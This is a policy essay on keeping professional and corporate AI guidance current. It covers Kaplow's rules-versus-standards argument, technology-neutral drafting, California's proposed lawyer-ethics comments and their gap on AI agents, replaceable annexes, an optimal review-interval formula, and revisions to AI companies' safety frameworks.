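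In legal theory, a rule settles in advance what people may do, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves the details to whoever judges the case later. Florida's proposal that AI agents should never take depositions is a rule, while California's demand for "meaningful" supervision is a standard.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that rules usually cost more to write, because the drafters have to settle the details first, and that standards cost more to use, because everyone who follows or enforces one must interpret it. Kaplow also argued that people's conduct is more likely to match a rule than a standard when they can cheaply find out what the rule requires.

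A precise rule is therefore worth the extra drafting only if enough people use it before it goes out of date. Suppose a precise rule takes a bar association 1,000 hours longer to write than a general standard, and saves each lawyer who uses AI three minutes a month. With 10,000 such lawyers, the rule saves 500 hours a month and makes up the extra drafting time in two months. With 200 lawyers, it saves ten hours a month and needs more than eight years to make up that time, but the median version of AI guidance has lasted only about 16 months. The small association would do better to write a general standard or copy a larger body's rule, as Mississippi's bar did with a passage from the American Bar Association.

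A rule can be precise and still last. The ban on naming a chatbot as an author is completely precise, and journals have never had to relax it. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether its content is settled in advance, and the authorship ban is a rule with hardly any detail.

In 2024 a New York City Bar Association committee chose flexible standards, explaining that in a developing area "lawyers need guardrails and not hard-and-fast restrictions" (quoted in NY Daily Record, 2024). It set out general guidelines in a chart, following California's example.

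### Technology-neutral wording and its critics

A technology-neutral text describes a duty or an outcome and doesn't depend on any product or technique. *Technology neutral drafting* (2016), a set of slides from the Canadian Institute for the Administration of Justice, gives legislators the usual advice to draft in general terms, specify outcomes instead of processes, and leave named technologies to subordinate legislation. The slides also quote a provision that lets courts allow for changes in technology since a law was made, but only as far as the law's text, purpose and context permit.

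The guidance for judges in England and Wales supports the use of neutral wording, since its clauses on responsibility lasted but its product names did not. But some legal scholars doubt that such wording works as well as its supporters think.

In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, Greenberg uses American copyright law as a case study. Its default rules have been technology-neutral for about four decades, yet Congress has revised it many times, and the law has treated equivalent technologies inconsistently. Greenberg proposes writing laws for known technologies, keeping them neutral within each domain, and having courts and agencies decide how they apply to new technologies. Industries also lobby hard for changes to copyright law, so neutral drafting may not be to blame for all the revisions.

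A text can also assume a technology without naming it. In *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, Birnhack looked for such assumptions in the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Birnhack found the directive more technologically neutral than one might expect of a text from the early 1990s based on laws from the early 1970s, but still found a particular view of technology in it, and concluded that purely neutral legislation is largely a myth.

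Bennett Moses argues that drafting techniques cannot guarantee that a law will keep working as technology changes. She says the aim should instead be a neutral legal system, in which agencies, courts and law reform bodies keep the treatment of different technologies fair. On that view, a bar association should be more concerned with who will notice when its wording fails than with finding perfect wording.

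### California leaves out "agentic AI"

The proposed comments on California's conduct rules are a current test of neutral drafting. The state's Supreme Court had asked about AI agents, but the ethics committee's summaries of the March and June drafts mention them only as background.

Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, argues that this gap was deliberate and a mistake. Duties written for tools that produce a single output do not fit a system that plans and acts over many steps. If lawyers must verify only the final document, they may miss errors in earlier steps, but if they must audit every step, they lose the time the agent saved. Stephens also asks who counts as the supervising lawyer when an agent runs overnight, and predicts that some lawyers will ignore rules they find unworkable.

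Stephens is an executive at Steno, a company that sells tools to trial lawyers, and vendors would benefit if lawyers could use agents with less checking. The article, dated 2 July, also criticises the March wording, which required lawyers to verify "any output", although the committee had replaced that wording on 12 June.

The replacement did not remove the problem, though. Morris, the litigator who commented on the June draft in a personal capacity, thinks that its phrase "all aspects" of AI use is just as unclear for agents. But Morris supports the decision not to write a separate AI rule, because products and terminology change while duties such as competence and confidentiality don't. The amount of review would instead depend on:

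- how much the task matters
- how far the system can act alone, and what it can reach
- whether the lawyer can trace its sources
- whether anyone outside the firm will rely or act on the result
- how much harm an error could do

Under this wording, an agent that can send email would need closer review than a grammar checker, without the rule having to name either. This is better than the exception Stephens considers, under which a thorough check of an agent's final output would be enough. That exception would name a technology whose boundaries are unclear, and it would not help a lawyer whose agent had skipped an important search.

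Birnhack's method helps explain what is wrong with the June draft. The committee named no product, but it illustrated "all aspects" of use with "inputs and outputs", which fits a chat window. An agent also takes actions, such as moving a file or sending a message, that are hard to classify as inputs or outputs. The draft therefore overlooks that software can act. Morris would add "recommendations, decisions, or actions" to the comment.

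General wording has also left lawyers unsure what to tell clients. Morris warns that under the softer June comment, lawyers may disclose every routine use of AI out of caution, or disclose nothing. Morris would restore the March test of significant risk or material effect.

Senate Bill 574 takes the opposite approach and regulates generative AI by name. JD Supra's *California Senate Passes SB 574 to Regulate Lawyers' Use of AI* quotes the definition in the version the Senate passed, which covers systems that can generate "derived synthetic content" resembling their training data. The bar's practical guidance defines the term more broadly, to cover any current or future system that produces outputs, recommendations or actions. If the final law kept the Senate's definition, lawyers will have to work with two meanings of "generative AI" from January. Most of today's agents would meet both definitions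 because they run on language models, but a future agent that worked in some other way might not meet the Senate's.

The statute could one day fail to cover a new kind of system, while the conduct comments will probably still apply to any system but offer no guidance on what lawyers should do about it. Having both may be better than either alone, provided somebody keeps them consistent. The Judicial Council will have to revisit its own AI standard, but Carolino mentions no deadline.

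The New York State Bar Association's guideline on agents is titled "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". Lawyers can find it today by the term "agentic AI", and the rest of the title will still make sense if people stop using that term.

### Principles with a replaceable annex

The Canadian drafting advice can work for professional bodies too. They can put duties in a main text that rarely changes and details about technology in an annex that they replace when necessary.

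Seven British professional bodies share a code for tax advisers called Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation. *Professional bodies publish guidance on using AI for tax work* (Cattell, 2026) explains that the code has several layers. Members must comply with its principles and its standards for tax planning, while help sheets and guidance on particular topics explain how to apply them. The latest edition took effect on 1 January 2026, and guidance on AI followed on 19 January.

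*Topical guidance covering the application of PCRT* (2026), in the copy published by the accountancy body ACCA, has a table of risks and possible safeguards for each of the code's five principles: integrity, objectivity, competence, confidentiality and professional behaviour. Descriptions of the technology are mostly in an appendix, which comes with a warning that new tools may have emerged since publication. A member who breaches the principles can face discipline whether or not the appendix is up to date.

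But the main text includes some claims about what AI does. It advises members to treat AI output as if a "less experienced junior colleague" had prepared it. That advice suits a tool that makes obvious mistakes, but it may not suit one that has more knowledge of tax law than the reviewer and makes rare, subtle mistakes. The main text also states that AI tools are "known to 'hallucinate'" and describes how public chatbots handle data. These claims would be safer in the appendix, because the judges' guidance had trouble with the same kinds of sentence.

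The appendix covers machine learning, computer vision, language processing and simple process automation, but from the start it had no entry for agents, although several had been on sale for months. The main text does better, using the example of tax-return software that can prepare and submit a filing, with human review as an optional setting. It advises members to find out what the software can do by itself and make sure that somebody can review the return before it is submitted. This advice never uses the word "agent", and it will apply to any product with that setting.

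New York's guidelines have a similar structure. The operative guidelines take up about 11 of the 96 pages, followed by a glossary of 15 terms and a long commentary. However, editing a glossary can change the rules. If a guideline applies to "consequential uses", a committee that edits the definition of that term changes what lawyers have to do. Bodies that use this design need to decide which parts of the annex their staff can change alone and which need a vote.

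Readers also have to consult more than one document, which is already a problem with the American Medical Association's policies. England's Department for Education has put most of its new detail on AI outside its main paper, but this has not satisfied schools. The tax bodies' AI guidance is less than a year old, so nobody knows yet whether they will replace the appendix more often than the rest.

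### Fixed review dates

A body can also commit to reviewing its guidance on a fixed date. Reviewing too often wastes effort, and reviewing too rarely leaves people following obsolete advice. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the best interval.

Suppose a professional body reviews its guidance every *T* months and immediately fixes any problem it finds. Each review costs *c*, obsolete guidance does harm worth *h* per month, and sound guidance has a chance λ of becoming obsolete in any month.

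1. The reviews cost *c*/*T* per month.
2. The chance that the guidance becomes obsolete between two reviews is about λ*T*.
3. If it does, this happens halfway through on average, so people follow obsolete guidance for *T*/2 months, at a cost of *hT*/2.
4. The average harm per interval is therefore λ*T* × *hT*/2, which is *h*λ*T*/2 per month.
5. The total monthly cost is *c*/*T* + *h*λ*T*/2. Longer intervals reduce the first part and increase the second, and the total is lowest when the two are equal:

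*T* ≈ √(2*c* / (*h*λ))

If the monthly chance of obsolescence, λ, stays constant, it equals 0.693 divided by the median number of months until the guidance becomes obsolete. A median of 24 months gives a λ of 2.9%.

| Text under review | Median life | Cost of a review, in months of harm | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance that lasts fairly well | 24 months | 1 | 8 months |
| Guidance at the median found for AI | 16 months | 1 | 7 months |
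| Guidance that dates quickly | 12 months | 1 | 6 months |
| Guidance where errors do less harm | 24 months | 4 | 17 months |
| Annex of products and settings | 6 months | ¼ | 2 months |
| General principles | 10 years | 1 | 19 months |

The square root makes the interval less sensitive to errors in the inputs. Halving the median life from 24 months to 12 shortens the interval only from about eight months to six. This is useful because nobody has measured *h*, and a body can only guess whether a month of obsolete advice does as much harm as a review costs. The formula also makes the interval slightly too short, because guidance can't become obsolete twice between reviews. An exact calculation gives about nine months for a 24-month median life and seven for a 12-month one.

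*c* includes only the expense of checking whether guidance needs to change. A body has to rewrite its guidance about as often whatever review interval it chooses, so the expense of rewriting hardly affects which interval is best. A review that ends with "no change" may take a small group an afternoon, so an annual review is probably too infrequent for most bodies.

The last two rows of the table support keeping details about the technology in an annex. A body with a single document has to review everything at the same interval, so it will review its principles too often or its product names too rarely.

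The main weakness of the calculation is λ. The 16-month median measures the time until guidance is replaced, so the true median life may be shorter. Guidance also doesn't go out of date at a steady rate, since one product launch can make several pages wrong at once. A body that reviews its guidance on fixed dates therefore still needs to be able to act between reviews.

Fixed review dates work best when missing one has a consequence. Australia's education ministers promised yearly reviews of their schools framework and carried out the first on time. New York City's moratorium on AI for younger pupils goes further because it covers only one school year, after which the city has to decide again. Automatic expiry forces a decision but can leave a gap if nobody agrees on a replacement, so it suits temporary bans better than duties that people need every day.

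### Why calling guidance "living" was not enough

The clearest failure of living guidance is in California, where the state bar did not revise its 2023 "living document" until the state's Supreme Court wrote to the bar.

The review that followed was sensible, but it could have started a year earlier. The ethics committee apparently had no standing team to decide whether the text still fitted the technology.

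In the staff report on the replacement, Mohebbi and Brewer would wait to amend the rules until the existing ones prove inadequate, but they don't say who would judge that or when the next review would take place. The State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* (2026) requires lawyers to reassess their AI systems periodically, and the bar could usefully do the same with its own text.

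NICE's COVID-19 guidelines came closer to being living documents, with weekly searches for evidence and a standing panel of experts. That approach is expensive, and a bar association has no equivalent of a database of clinical trials. But it could ask one person to report each month on a few kinds of events that have already forced revisions elsewhere, such as court sanctions, product launches and new legislation.

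Appointing a permanent committee is a good start, though it doesn't guarantee quick updates. New York's 2024 task force recommended that a standing section or committee oversee periodic updates, according to National Law Review. The state association now has a Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies, but its guidelines came out 30 months after the task force's report, which is as long as California took. The new text includes a recommendation to "approve periodic updates". If that allows the committee to revise the glossary and commentary without going to the House of Delegates each time, the next version should take much less time.

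### Rules that depend on measured capability

AI companies have tried to write rules that respond automatically as the technology changes. In a safety framework, a company lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and plans stronger safeguards for models that reach it. For example, one threshold is whether a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Since the threshold applies to any model, the company should not have to rewrite the rule for each release.

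Rules tied to capability thresholds have worked at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold that requires them.

The documents themselves have not lasted especially long. By February 2026 three leading companies had revised their frameworks at least seven times:

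| Framework | First version | Later versions | Months between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | October 2024, March 2025, May 2025, February 2026 | 13, 5, 2, 9 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | February 2025, September 2025 | 9, 7 |

The median gap is nine months, close to the ten months for professional guidance that issuers have already replaced. Some of the revisions were small, and both figures leave out versions still in force. But the comparison gives no evidence that capability thresholds make a document last longer. The companies have kept changing their minds about what to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in its framework, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

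The main objection to these frameworks is that a company can weaken its own rules just when they would start to constrain it. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed its policy so that the Level 3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready.

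The developers reply that rigid promises can make things worse. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the world may become less safe. OpenAI says it would confirm that the risks had really changed before making any adjustment, and would announce the adjustment publicly. The developers also say that the science of testing is young and that their policies should improve with experience.

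The replies give good reasons for allowing revisions, but they don't explain why only the company should approve them. A framework could let changes that strengthen safeguards take effect immediately but require a notice period or an outside body's agreement for changes that weaken them. A published list of changes helps only if it is complete. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI's list for 2025 omitted a reduction in its testing of fine-tuned models.

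Professional bodies have one advantage, because they write rules for their members and often answer to a court, a legislature or a regulator. They can still soften a rule under pressure from the people it binds. California's committee dropped its requirement to verify every output after public comments, though it had good reasons and published a marked-up draft that anyone could check.

Tax advisers already have a modest rule of this kind. ACCA advises them to be cautious with an updated AI tool until it has proved at least as effective as the earlier version. The amount of care therefore depends on a test, whatever the tool is called. This is hard for a small firm to follow, because it would need a set of past cases with known answers and would have to rerun them after every update. A professional body could build such a set once and share it. Kaplow's reasoning about the cost of rules suggests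 that this would be worthwhile when thousands of members used the same tools.

A simpler rule for agents could depend on whether the software has permission to send email, file documents, move money or delete records, which a firm can check without a benchmark. The rule could require a named person to approve any of these actions beforehand, and it would apply equally to an agent and to tax-return software with its review step switched off. Firms would need to check the permissions again after each update, since a vendor can add a new one without changing the product's name.
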